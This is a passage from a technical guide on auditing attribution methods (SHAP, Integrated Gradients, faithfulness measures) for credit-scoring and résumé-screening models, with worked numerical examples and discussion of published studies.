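| Leaked outcome information | Find out when the lender learns each value | The lender learns it only after the decision |
| A data error | Compare the entry with the source document | The entry is wrong, impossible or a code for missing data |
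| An input on a wider scale | Change its units in both the data and the model | The shares change but the scores don't |
| A baseline far away on one input | Repeat with other reasonable baselines | The input loses its lead when the baseline has a similar value |

More than one of these can apply. An input can predict default well and also be a proxy, in which case its accuracy doesn't settle whether the lender should use it.

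In *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a good example of the first check. They predicted company bankruptcies from five accounting variables and a score based on distress-related language in annual reports. The text score held about 39% of the mean absolute SHAP value, which they took to show that the model relied materially on the score, not that they had found a cause. Better evidence that the model should rely on the score came from a separate test on held-out data, where adding it to the accounting variables raised AUC from 0.83 to 0.90 and the share of bankruptcies among the tenth of companies ranked riskiest from 44% to 65%.

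The text score combines five types of language, including signs of trouble with funding and debt agreements. If each type had been a separate input, it would probably have had a much smaller share of the attribution. Whether a model looks concentrated can therefore depend on how its developer groups information into inputs.

Leakage occurs when the training data include information the lender wouldn't have when deciding on an application. A field for money recovered by debt collectors, for example, would predict default almost perfectly in old records but would be blank for every new applicant. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by dropping inputs that Lending Club recorded only after making the loan. Both a leak and a sound rule can produce high accuracy on old data, but an auditor can tell them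 apart by checking when the inputs were recorded.

Data errors are sometimes easy to see. The raw data in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* included a person aged 144 and another who had been in a job for 123 years, so the researchers capped these inputs at 100 and 50. But the input with the error may not have the largest share. Suppose the example lender uses 99 as a code for an unknown number of inquiries. If the model reads it as 99 inquiries, the example applicant's score would rise from 1 to 49. With the clean record as the baseline, Baseline Shapley would give 26.25 to card use, 24.75 to inquiries and 1 to late payments. Card use still ranks first, although the error is in the inquiries, because the two inputs share their joint effect. The effective number falls only from 2.42 to 2.08. The total attribution rises from 4 to 52, which is a much clearer warning, but an auditor who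 looked only at shares would miss it.

Scale matters most for raw gradients, which depend on the units of the inputs. Card use accounts for 90% of the example applicant's total gradient. If the lender recorded card use as a percentage instead of a fraction, inquiries would account for 92%, and the explanation would look about equally concentrated.

The distance from the baseline also affects Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. Chalasani and colleagues derive a formula for models that apply a single function to a weighted sum of the inputs, as logistic regression does:

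IGᵢ = [f(x) − f(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on input i. An input's share depends on its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so an input with a small weight can dominate if it is far enough from the baseline. In the example model, the applicant's effective number is 2, 2.65, 1.6 or 1, depending on which of the four narrowly approved people used earlier is the baseline. It is 1 for the person who differs from the applicant only in card use.

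### Why low concentration doesn't reassure

A model can depend heavily on one kind of information even when no single input has a large share of the attribution. Suppose the example lender replaced card use with the average of ten identical copies of it. Every applicant's score would stay the same. With a clean record as the baseline, each copy would get about 6% of the example applicant's attribution, and late payments would rank first with 25%. The effective number would rise from 2.42 to about 8.5, although the ten copies together would still account for 62%.

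Real credit files contain many near-copies of this kind, such as balances on all cards and balances on bank cards. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), which used data from the credit bureau Experian, therefore groups inputs with correlations above 0.7 and adds up their SHAP values. Geng and colleagues also add up the values for categories they split into several yes-or-no columns, such as renting or owning a home. The auditor should add the signed values before taking the absolute value. If two columns for the same category have attributions of 0.3 and −0.2, the category contributed 0.1, not 0.5.

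Grouping creates the opposite problem, because a large group can dominate just by having many members. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) reports both sums and averages for this reason. Bank transaction data had the largest sum, but loan details and financial information, such as rent and income, had higher averages per input. The sum is the right figure for judging how much the model depends on transaction data, while the average is better for judging whether a typical transaction input matters.

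One input can also hide the influence of another. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a record of previous default ranked 16th of 17 inputs, but the loan grade, which ranked second, already reflected the applicant's credit history. Past defaults may therefore have mattered more than their low rank suggests. Adding up the attributions of correlated columns might not reveal this, so the auditor has to ask how the lender calculates each composite input.

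### Concentration for one applicant and for many

Averaging over applicants can hide concentration. Suppose half the example lender's applicants have used two thirds of their card limit and have no late payments or inquiries, while the other half have two late payments and zero for every other feature. Relative to a clean record, card use contributes 1 for everyone in the first half, and late payments contribute 1 for everyone in the second. Card use and late payments each have a global share of 50%, so the global effective number is 2, but each applicant's effective number is 1.

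Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, tested this situation with synthetic data in which one input determined the right answer for half the records and a second input determined it for the rest. They trained a neural network, calculated LIME attributions for 2,000 records and grouped similar attributions together. The typical explanation assigned 93% of the attribution to the first input in one group of 953 records, and 95% to the second input in the other group of 1,047. Averaging across both groups would have given about 47% and 53%, a split that fits almost none of the records.

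Grouping attributions this way is useful, but the groups depend on the attribution method. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched to Integrated Gradients, the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline. With the baseline they chose, the groups had 610 and 1,390 records, even though the true split was even.

Averaging different explanations of the same decision also spreads the attribution across more features. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has the lowest possible entropy, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest. Averaging the comparisons with the four narrowly approved people gives an effective number of 2.99, which is higher than for any single comparison.

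Global shares also give more weight to people whose scores are further from the baseline. The applicant with the missing-data code would count 13 times as much as the example applicant. An auditor can avoid this by calculating shares and effective numbers for each applicant first, then reporting the median, the range and how often each input ranks first. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, eight inputs made up 80% of the global attribution, but six were enough for the median applicant.

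Averages cause similar problems in other kinds of audit. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a study of 4 million job applications which found that a tool can pass a bias audit overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles.

### Conclusions drawn in published work

In most published credit examples, researchers explain models they built themselves rather than audit deployed systems. Their conclusions often go beyond what the attributions support.

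*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) concludes from SHAP summaries that three credit models rely significantly on external credit scores. *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (2025) concludes that its model relies mainly on external scores and the amount of credit. The attributions support these conclusions if "rely" means that these inputs have the largest average effect on the output, but they don't show that the external scores are accurate or fair. Because an external score is the output of another model, an auditor who finds this kind of concentration should investigate that model next.

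*Predicting and Explaining Customer Data Sharing in the Open Banking* (2025) reports that 33 inputs made up 80% of the SHAP importance in one of its models, and it presents this balance as a strength of SHAP. The spread could instead come from the model or from overlapping inputs. The top three inputs, with 16.7%, 8.1% and 6.6% of the importance, all count customers' activity in mobile or other digital channels and together account for 31%.

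*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls its attributions diffuse because the top five of 17 inputs held 67.4% of the total attribution, not almost 75% as an earlier draft had said. The correction was useful, but the label is debatable, since five inputs would hold only 29% if all 17 had equal shares. One input is also the ratio of two others, loan amount and applicant income, so grouping these three would probably make the attributions look more concentrated.

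If the same input ranks first each time a model is retrained, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of training. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), the customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of 100 retrained models and second in the other four, while inputs in the middle of the ranking were much less stable. But a leaked field or a systematic data error could be just as stable, because every retrained model would learn from the same faulty data.

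The best-known hiring example is a CV-screening tool. According to NYCLU, the strongest indicators of success it found were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* gives the same account. Both sources are second-hand, and neither gives the two factors' shares of the score. If the accounts are right, the factors themselves are a convincing reason to distrust the tool, however concentrated the attribution was. A first name would be an unacceptable reason to prefer a candidate even if it accounted for only 5% of the score.

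### Why there is no general threshold

If a regulator investigated only models in which one input holds more than half the attribution, it would flag a sound model that relies mostly on payment history and pass one that gives a small share to a proxy.

The figure also depends on choices unrelated to whether the model is sound. For the example applicant, the effective number is 2.42 when the output is log-odds and 2 when it is the decision, with the same method and baseline. It rises to 8.5 if the lender copies one column ten times. A lender required to stay below a maximum share could pass by splitting its inputs, without changing any decisions.

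Training choices also affect how concentrated attributions are. Chalasani and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect spam, with and without a penalty that pushes weak weights towards zero. The penalty raised the average Gini index of the attributions by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. A threshold that limits concentration could therefore discourage lenders from using simpler models that are easier to explain and almost as accurate.

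Comparing versions of the same lender's model is more useful, provided the output, method, baseline and groups of inputs stay the same. If card use accounted for about 40% of the typical refused applicant's attribution last year and accounts for 80% this year, something has changed, and the auditor can work through the six possible causes. A steady share doesn't show that the model is sound, since it may have used a proxy from the start, so the auditor should also check any input that looks hard to justify, however small its share.

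## Testing an attribution finding against the model's behaviour

An attribution condenses many runs of a model into a few numbers, which readers can easily over-interpret. If card use has a large positive attribution, for example, an applicant will probably conclude that paying off part of the balance would lower the score. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about the model, and an auditor should test it by running the model with a lower balance.

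### What attributions can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing on questions of this kind. It considers someone who sees a record's attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the score stays the same when input j moves by up to δ from the record's value. Under the alternative, the score changes substantially. The rule for choosing has a specificity, which is the probability of accepting the null when it is true, and a sensitivity, which is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false. Both refer to the model that is hardest for the rule. The theorem states that

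specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Rejecting the null at random 70% of the time, without looking at the attributions, gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are. Linearity matters because, when a score is a sum of separate functions of each input, linearity makes each input's attribution depend only on that input's function. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight segments, which neural networks with ReLU can represent.

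To see how the proof works, suppose card use affects the score only through one term, which is 0 for an empty card and 1.5 for a full one. With the clean record as the baseline, any complete and linear method attributes 1.5 to card use. But the term could have any of these shapes.

| Term for card use | Attribution | Change in score when card use falls from 100% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.15 |
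| Rises to 1.5 at 50% card use, then stays flat | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rises to 2 at 80% card use, then falls to 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

A rule based only on the 1.5 must reject the null with the same probability, p, in all three rows. It is right about the flat term with probability 1 − p and about the others with probability p, so its specificity can't exceed 1 − p and its sensitivity can't exceed p. Conversely, two terms can match exactly above 80% card use and still have different attributions, because they start from different values at zero.

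The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At a full card, the gradients of the three terms are 1.5, 0 and −2.5, which correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. However, an applicant couldn't learn from the gradient of 0 that cutting card use below 50% lowers the score.

The paper also tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on neural networks that it repeatedly trained to high accuracy on real data. The recourse task was to infer from the attributions whether the model's output rises or falls with an input. The spurious-feature task was to infer whether the output responds to the input at all. Results were close to random guessing on a wine-quality dataset for the first task and on the image dataset CIFAR-10 for the second. Some rules were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other.

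A worst-case theorem doesn't show that attributions mislead about every model. A lender can rule out some of the troublesome functions, as Equifax does by making each input push the score in only one direction for everyone. The third term in the table would then be impossible, and a positive attribution would show that raising card use never lowers the risk score. But the attribution still wouldn't show whether the model contained the first term or the second. The theorem is also consistent with the claim that card use accounts for 1.5 of the gap from a clean record, which is true of all three terms.

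In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with every model of a given type that produces the applicant's score, then keep those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, which roughly means that its members are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are informative only about functions with limited slopes and curvature.

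Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from these explanations unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Their conclusion is too strong for an auditor who only wants to divide up a score gap, since the 1.5 is an exact fact about two records, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to predict a third record's score.

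### Changing the record and running the model again

An auditor with query access doesn't have to infer the model's behaviour from attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that simply running the model many times can outperform both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of an input, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of size ε within δ of the applicant's entry. With n queries, a test exists that never reports an effect where there is none, and has

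sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If someone has used half their card limit, the auditor might search the whole range from 0 to 100%, so δ is 0.5. If L is 5 and ε is 0.1, sensitivity is 57% with ten queries and 98% with fifty. A boosted-tree model's score has no such limit on how fast it changes, because it jumps at each split, but an auditor who has the model file can query both sides of every threshold.

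For the example applicant, replacing the full card with an empty one lowers the score from 1 to −2, and the lender approves. As before, removing only the late payments gives 0 and removing only the inquiries gives −0.5, and the lender refuses in both cases. An auditor can use these results to test conclusions people might draw from the attributions.

| Attribution finding | Prediction someone might draw from it | Result |
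|---|---|---|
| Late payments added 1, compared with a clean record | Removing them lowers the score by 1, whatever the other entries are | True |
| Card use contributed most, compared with a clean record | Removing it lowers the score more than removing either other entry | True: it lowers the score by 3, compared with 1 and 1.5 |
| Late payments contributed 1 and inquiries 0.75, compared with a clean record | Removing late payments lowers the score more than removing inquiries | False: the reductions are 1 and 1.5 |
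| Card use contributed 0, compared with a narrowly approved applicant who has a full card | Lowering card use doesn't change the score | False: the score falls to −2 |

The last two attributions are correct, but the predictions don't follow from them. Baseline Shapley assigns inquiries only half of their joint effect with card use, but removing the inquiries eliminates all of it. Removing the card balance eliminates the same joint effect, so adding up the three separate reductions counts that effect twice and gives 5.5, more than the whole gap of 4. An auditor shouldn't present these reductions as shares of the score.

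Card use got a zero for a different reason, which is that both people have full cards. All four records that Baseline Shapley scored to compare them also had full cards, so the comparison didn't test a lower balance. The zero means only that card use doesn't contribute to the difference between these two people's scores, and the query shows that the model responds strongly to it. The audit report can include both results if it says which comparison produced each.

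The simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* contains a less extreme case, the refused applicant whose leading factor moved from delinquency to revolving credit when the reference group changed. This person was using 53% of their revolving credit, while average use in the second group was 27%. Querying the model with this applicant's credit use lowered to a given level would return the same score in both audits, because the score doesn't depend on the reference group.

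Query results show how the model would score a different record, which may not be the record the applicant ends up with after trying to improve it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that explanations based on changed records often ignore causal links between inputs, such as the effect of income on savings. Suppose the example applicant takes out a new loan to bring card use down to 45%, and applying for it adds a fourth inquiry. Changing card use alone gives a score of −1.02, which the lender would approve, but the extra inquiry raises the score to −0.92, and the lender would decline.

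Attributions often point people to inputs that wouldn't help them. Using data on home equity credit, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations included no input that the person could change to get a different decision. Restricting the explanations to inputs that people can change in principle helped only slightly. For a logistic regression, it raised the share of SHAP explanations with a useful input from 22.7% to 29.7%. A lender that wants to tell applicants how to qualify should therefore search for changes that would alter the decision, instead of reporting the inputs with the largest attributions.

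### Records that no applicant could have

A query is misleading if the changed record is impossible, for example because card use no longer matches the balance and limit. For someone who owes $4,000 on a $5,000 limit, the auditor could reach 10% card use by lowering the balance to $500 or by raising the limit to $40,000. A model that also uses the balance and limit may score the two records differently, so the auditor should report which one they tested.

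Kernel SHAP and LIME both create many unrealistic records. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier work showing that a developer can exploit this to hide a model's bias by making its explanations look harmless.

For example, a lender's code could penalise certain postcodes only when a record's card use equals its balance divided by its limit. A record that fails this check probably came from an auditor's software, so the attributions would hide much of the postcode's effect. Changing only the postcode on a real record would reveal that effect, unless the developer had found a way to recognise the changed record too.

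Such code can't easily evade a check against the decision log, because the lender scored those records before the audit began. The auditor can look for pairs of past applicants who are alike except for their postcode and compare their scores. However, close matches may be rare, and the two applicants may differ in some other input that affects the score.

### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers also use faithfulness measures, which test an explanation as a whole. Most of them change some of the record's entries and check whether the score responds as the explanation implies. These four can compare the possible contents of a notice that gives two reasons:

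- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the auditor replaces the named inputs with baseline values. A larger fall is better.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the auditor keeps only the named inputs and replaces the rest. A smaller fall is better.
- A deletion test replaces inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the fall in the score. A larger average is better.
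- An insertion test starts from the baseline, restores the applicant's entries in order of rank, and averages the score. A higher average is better.

The next table compares two possible notices for the example applicant, with the clean record as the baseline. For deletion and insertion, card use ranks first, the other input named in the notice second, and the omitted input last.

| Measure | Card use and late payments | Card use and inquiries | Better notice |
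|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 4 | 3 | Card use and late payments |
| Sufficiency | 1.5 | 1 | Card use and inquiries |
| Deletion | 2.75 | 2.5 | Card use and late payments |
| Insertion | −1 | −0.875 | Card use and inquiries |

The measures disagree because of the joint effect. Once the card balance has been replaced, replacing the inquiries too does not change the score. But when a full card is the only other entry, adding the inquiries raises the score by 1.5, compared with only 1 for adding the late payments.

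Infidelity tests the attribution values themselves. It compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that occurs. If each change replaces a set S of entries with baseline values, the formula is

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ∈S φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x with S replaced)])²]

where E is the average over the sets the auditor tries, and lower is better. Suppose one explanation gives the Baseline Shapley values of 2.25, 1 and 0.75, and another gives the effects of removing each entry by itself, which are 3, 1 and 1.5. If the auditor replaces one entry at a time, the infidelity is 0.375 for the Shapley values and 0 for the removal effects. If the auditor tries all seven possible sets equally often, it is 0.32 for the Shapley values and 0.64 for the removal effects. The better explanation depends on which changes the auditor decides to try.

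Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They construct a score with four inputs and three competing explanations of the same output.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
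| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The model is fairly ordinary, in that switching on an input never lowers its score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that the measures differ in which claim they derive from an explanation, which changed records they use to test that claim, and how they combine the results. They argue that better measurement won't remove the disagreement, because these are choices about what faithfulness means in a particular setting. An auditor has to choose a measure that suits the notice's purpose and explain the choice.

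A measure can also favour a method because the two share assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues show this for the Wells Fargo procedure, which reports the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley values. They derive a measure that uses Kernel SHAP's weights to correlate the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors that the auditor has replaced. The procedure selects exactly the notices that do best on this measure. An auditor who used it would approve every correctly computed notice without learning whether Shapley values were the right basis for choosing reasons.

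All these measures also have the problem of unrealistic records. A deletion test that replaces card use but leaves the balance and limit unchanged may give a method a high score for correctly describing the model's behaviour on records that no applicant could have. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the narrowly approved applicant with a full card, replacing card use changes nothing, and a deletion test will give a lower score to any explanation that ranks card use first.

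### Two factors that act together

The choice of measure can determine whether an applicant is told about an important factor. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect equally, so short history and high credit use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

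Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a lender applies the same penalty whether an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use or both. For someone with both, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would rank as having no effect.

In the US, the commentary to Regulation B forbids a creditor from leaving a principal reason out of an adverse action notice, but it doesn't explain how to rank factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress wanted these notices to educate applicants and help them correct errors, as well as to discourage discrimination. This favours highlighting factors that would make a large difference if corrected, though Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule for choosing them.

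An auditor can calculate both rankings to address this. If changing an omitted factor alone would lower the score more than changing one of the named factors, the auditor should ask the lender to justify the omission. A longer list would often avoid the problem. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a notice with four reasons would include all the factors.

### Retraining the model and planting a rule

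Another common test is to remove an input, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. This shows whether the lender needs the input, but little about how the deployed model uses it. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two identical indicators of the same delinquency. Removing either one loses no information because the other remains, so both appear to contribute nothing. The test overcounts when two inputs are informative only in combination, because all the information is lost whichever one is removed, and adding the two losses counts it twice.

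The example lender would have the first problem if inquiries always accompanied a full card in its past data, as in the earlier example of two models that predict equally well. Retraining without inquiries would then not reduce accuracy, even though removing the example applicant's inquiries still lowers the deployed model's score by 1.5.

The auditor can also check the attribution software by adding a rule with a known effect to a copy of the lender's model. For example, the rule might add 1 to the score of anyone from a chosen postcode. For an applicant from that postcode and a baseline from elsewhere, Baseline Shapley should attribute exactly 1 to the postcode. Integrated Gradients may attribute 0 if the code applies the rule as a threshold, because the gradient does not capture the jump. In that case, the method could also miss such a rule in the lender's own model.

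Writing the rule into the model is safer than planting a pattern in the training data, because a trained model may learn only part of the pattern, or none of it. The rule should also be as complicated as the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Sudjianto and Burakov planted an effect in their simulated credit data in which the age of a credit file counted for or against an applicant depending on how much credit they used. The standard scorecard measure, which gives each category one value for everybody, often missed the effect, but their own estimates for individual applicants recovered it. A simpler effect wouldn't have exposed the difference between the two methods.

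A method that passes this test may still fail to reveal a rule that nobody knows to look for. The auditor knows which input to examine when the rule is planted, but in a real audit might overlook the same attribution among hundreds of others.

### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

FinRegLab's study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, which compared nine tools' reasons for refusal, also tested the tools against the models' behaviour. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Analysis* (2023) describes how the researchers built four credit card models of varying complexity using credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Some of the participating companies added their own models, including combinations of boosted trees. The team then applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and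 Zest AI) and open-source methods such as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among applicants and measures the effect.

Researchers have tested fidelity by changing the inputs that a tool named as important and measuring how much the model's predictions moved. They compared this with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs and inputs closely correlated with the named ones. The random comparison is easy to pass when a model has hundreds of inputs and most of them barely matter. The correlated comparison is harder and more useful, because it shows whether the tool has found the input that the model relies on or only one correlated with it.

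Some tools passed reliably on both simple and complex models, and others didn't. The gap between good and bad tools was usually widest for complex models, which lenders most need help to explain. The tools with the highest fidelity also tended to agree more with one another. Many tools based on SHAP did well but some did not, probably because they implemented the method and sampled records differently. A lender therefore can't show that its explanations are reliable just by saying that it uses SHAP.

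The best tool varied from one regulatory task to another. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting Policy Findings* (2023) adds that lenders can evaluate tools without knowing the true explanation, by comparing the tools with each other and with objective benchmarks. These results are several years old, so they are a poor guide to choosing a vendor now, but an auditor can still repeat the fidelity test on a current model.

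The study also tested whether explanations helped lenders make models fairer. The seven companies listed the ten inputs that contributed most to differences between groups, and four recommended ways to reduce them. Two of the responses suggested dropping the inputs most closely related to the disparities. FinRegLab reported that this significantly reduced accuracy without significantly improving fairness, probably because many inputs in credit data overlap, so the remaining ones can supply much of the same information.

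Automated searches offered larger improvements in fairness for a smaller loss of accuracy, and the improvements carried over to a test population with a different mix of applicants. The researchers' own method trained models to maximise a weighted combination of accuracy and fairness, then varied the weight to produce a range of alternatives. Another tool searched through combinations of inputs and training settings without using data on protected traits. Even when an attribution correctly identifies an input that widens a gap between groups, an auditor should retrain the model without that input and measure the gap again before recommending its removal.

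### Accurate explanations of wrong decisions

An explanation can pass all these tests and still describe a decision that the lender should reverse. This happens to the applicant whose card looks full only because the bank failed to report its limit. A large attribution to card use is accurate, because the model scored the applicant as having a full card, but the lender would have approved the loan if the bank had reported the limit.

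*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common explanation methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, are of limited use to people who want to contest a decision. Advice on how to get a better result next time assumes that the refusal was correct and the person would not have repaid. Someone contesting the refusal believes it was a mistake and needs evidence of that. One kind of evidence is incorrect information in the person's record that would change the decision if corrected. To establish this, the auditor has to compare the record with bank statements or other source documents, then run the model on the corrected version. Attributions can help the auditor choose which entries to check first, but they can't show that an entry is wrong.

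Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision and evidence strong enough to overturn it. An attribution showing that card use contributed 2.25 to the score is neither kind of evidence, because it doesn't indicate an error. A finding that the lender would have approved the same record with a different race should at least trigger a review.

An input change used to test an attribution finding doesn't have to be the smallest one that would reverse the decision. In Huang and Grote's example, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. An employer that reported only the smallest change could tell him about the experience and leave out race. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any change that reverses the decision if it involves an input the employer isn't allowed to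 use and the result is robust.

An auditor has to test prohibited inputs in combination as well as separately, because a model might reject a Black woman whom it would also reject as a white woman or a Black man, but accept as a white man. Five yes-or-no traits give 31 combinations of changes. An auditor can easily run them all, but an employer or lender is unlikely to list them in a letter. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes to their own records, which would also make it harder for a company to show them only the explanations that suit it. However, if a model doesn't take race or sex as an input, changing that trait has no effect, and the auditor still has to test for proxies.

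A model may also be wrong about someone because the patterns it learned don't apply to them. Changing entries shows how the model behaves, but not whether its prediction is right. To check that, the auditor would need to know whether similar people repaid their loans. Lenders usually have that information only for people they approved, so even an auditor with full access to the model may be unable to show that a refused applicant would have repaid.

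## Auditing hiring scores and models that read text

A credit model receives the same inputs for every applicant, such as card use and late payments, but a model that scores résumés receives text, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Two résumés can describe the same experience in almost entirely different words, such as "led a team of 12" and "managed a dozen people". Attribution software gives each token a number, and the auditor has to turn those numbers into findings about experience, education or sex.

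If an employer screens résumés with a chatbot, the auditor also has to choose which output to explain, because the chatbot produces text. Sarpong and Commey list several options, including the score for one token and the probability of a whole answer. If the chatbot answers yes or no, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are convenient. If it writes out its reasoning first, the answer also depends on that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by attributing every generated token to all the tokens before it.

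### A short résumé

Suppose a made-up screening model reads this résumé:

> Maria. Captain, women's chess club. Sales manager.

Text models represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. This model uses only two per word, and their meanings are clear.

| Word | Experience | Signals a woman |
|---|---|---|
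| Maria | 0 | 1 |
| Captain | 1 | 0 |
| women's | 0 | 1 |
| manager | 2 | 0 |
| All other words | 0 | 0 |

The model adds up each column to get E for experience and W for signs that the applicant is a woman. The score is

f = E − min(W, 1)

so the model subtracts 1 for women, however many signs there are. Maria scores 3 − 1 = 2. The employer interviews people who score at least 2.5, so it rejects her, but it would have interviewed a man with the same experience.

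Integrated Gradients, with zeros as the baseline, gives each number in an embedding its own attribution. A token's attribution is the sum of these values, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains. From the baseline to Maria's résumé, W rises from 0 to 2, but the penalty stops growing when W reaches 1, halfway along. The average gradient for W is therefore −0.5, and "Maria" and "women's" get −0.5 each.

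| Method | Maria | Captain | women's | manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline Shapley | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The top two methods miss the discrimination completely, because either word alone triggers the full penalty. Repeated signals like this are common in text. A name, a college, a club and a pronoun can all point to the same trait. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes how even the wording of a résumé can suggest the writer's sex.

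### No natural "absent" word

Zeros worked as a baseline here because they meant no experience and no sign of sex. In a real model, an all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommended it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

Other researchers have used the padding token, which fills up short texts, or the mask token, which hides words that some models learn to guess during training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask, because an untrained padding token could lie close to a real word. In the example, if padding had the same embedding as "Maria", (0, 1), a baseline made of padding would already carry the full penalty. Both "Maria" and "women's" would then get 0, and the attributions would still add up correctly to the gap between the two scores.

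An auditor can score the baseline itself to check whether its output is close to the desired zero. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a text of up to 50 mask tokens had an output of 0.08, compared with 0.69 for padding tokens. The outputs were much further from zero with only one token, at 1.36 for a mask and 1.40 for padding.

Most chatbots have no suitable mask because they are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token instead of filling in hidden ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) could use a mask baseline because its model had seen masks throughout training, but it points out that ordinary autoregressive models never learned to treat zeros and padding as missing information. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internals, and Sarpong and Commey consider the many passes that Integrated Gradients needs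 to be too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

Even with a suitable model, an auditor has many settings to choose. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts eight versions of Integrated Gradients for text, made by combining two output scales, two baselines and two numbers of steps. For a hiring audit of a chatbot, changing the text and rerunning the model is usually the better option.

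### Removing text and grouping tokens

Removing text needs only query access, but the remaining words can change meaning. Deleting "five" from "five years in sales" leaves "years in sales", which could suggest more experience. Replacing a phrase with a realistic alternative, such as "men's chess club" for "women's chess club", avoids this problem. The attribution then measures how the score changes between the two phrases.

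A 400-token résumé has far too many combinations of tokens to test, but a résumé divided into six parts has only 64 combinations. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes grouping tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs for this reason. It also proposes using earlier results to choose which parts to remove next, which reduces the number of queries.

An auditor who already has token attributions can add them up for each part of the résumé, but this grouping can hide what the auditor is looking for.

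| Grouping | Sum of Integrated Gradients attributions |
|---|---|
| By line | Name −0.5, club 0.5, job 2 |
| By factor | Signs of sex −1, leadership 1, job 2 |

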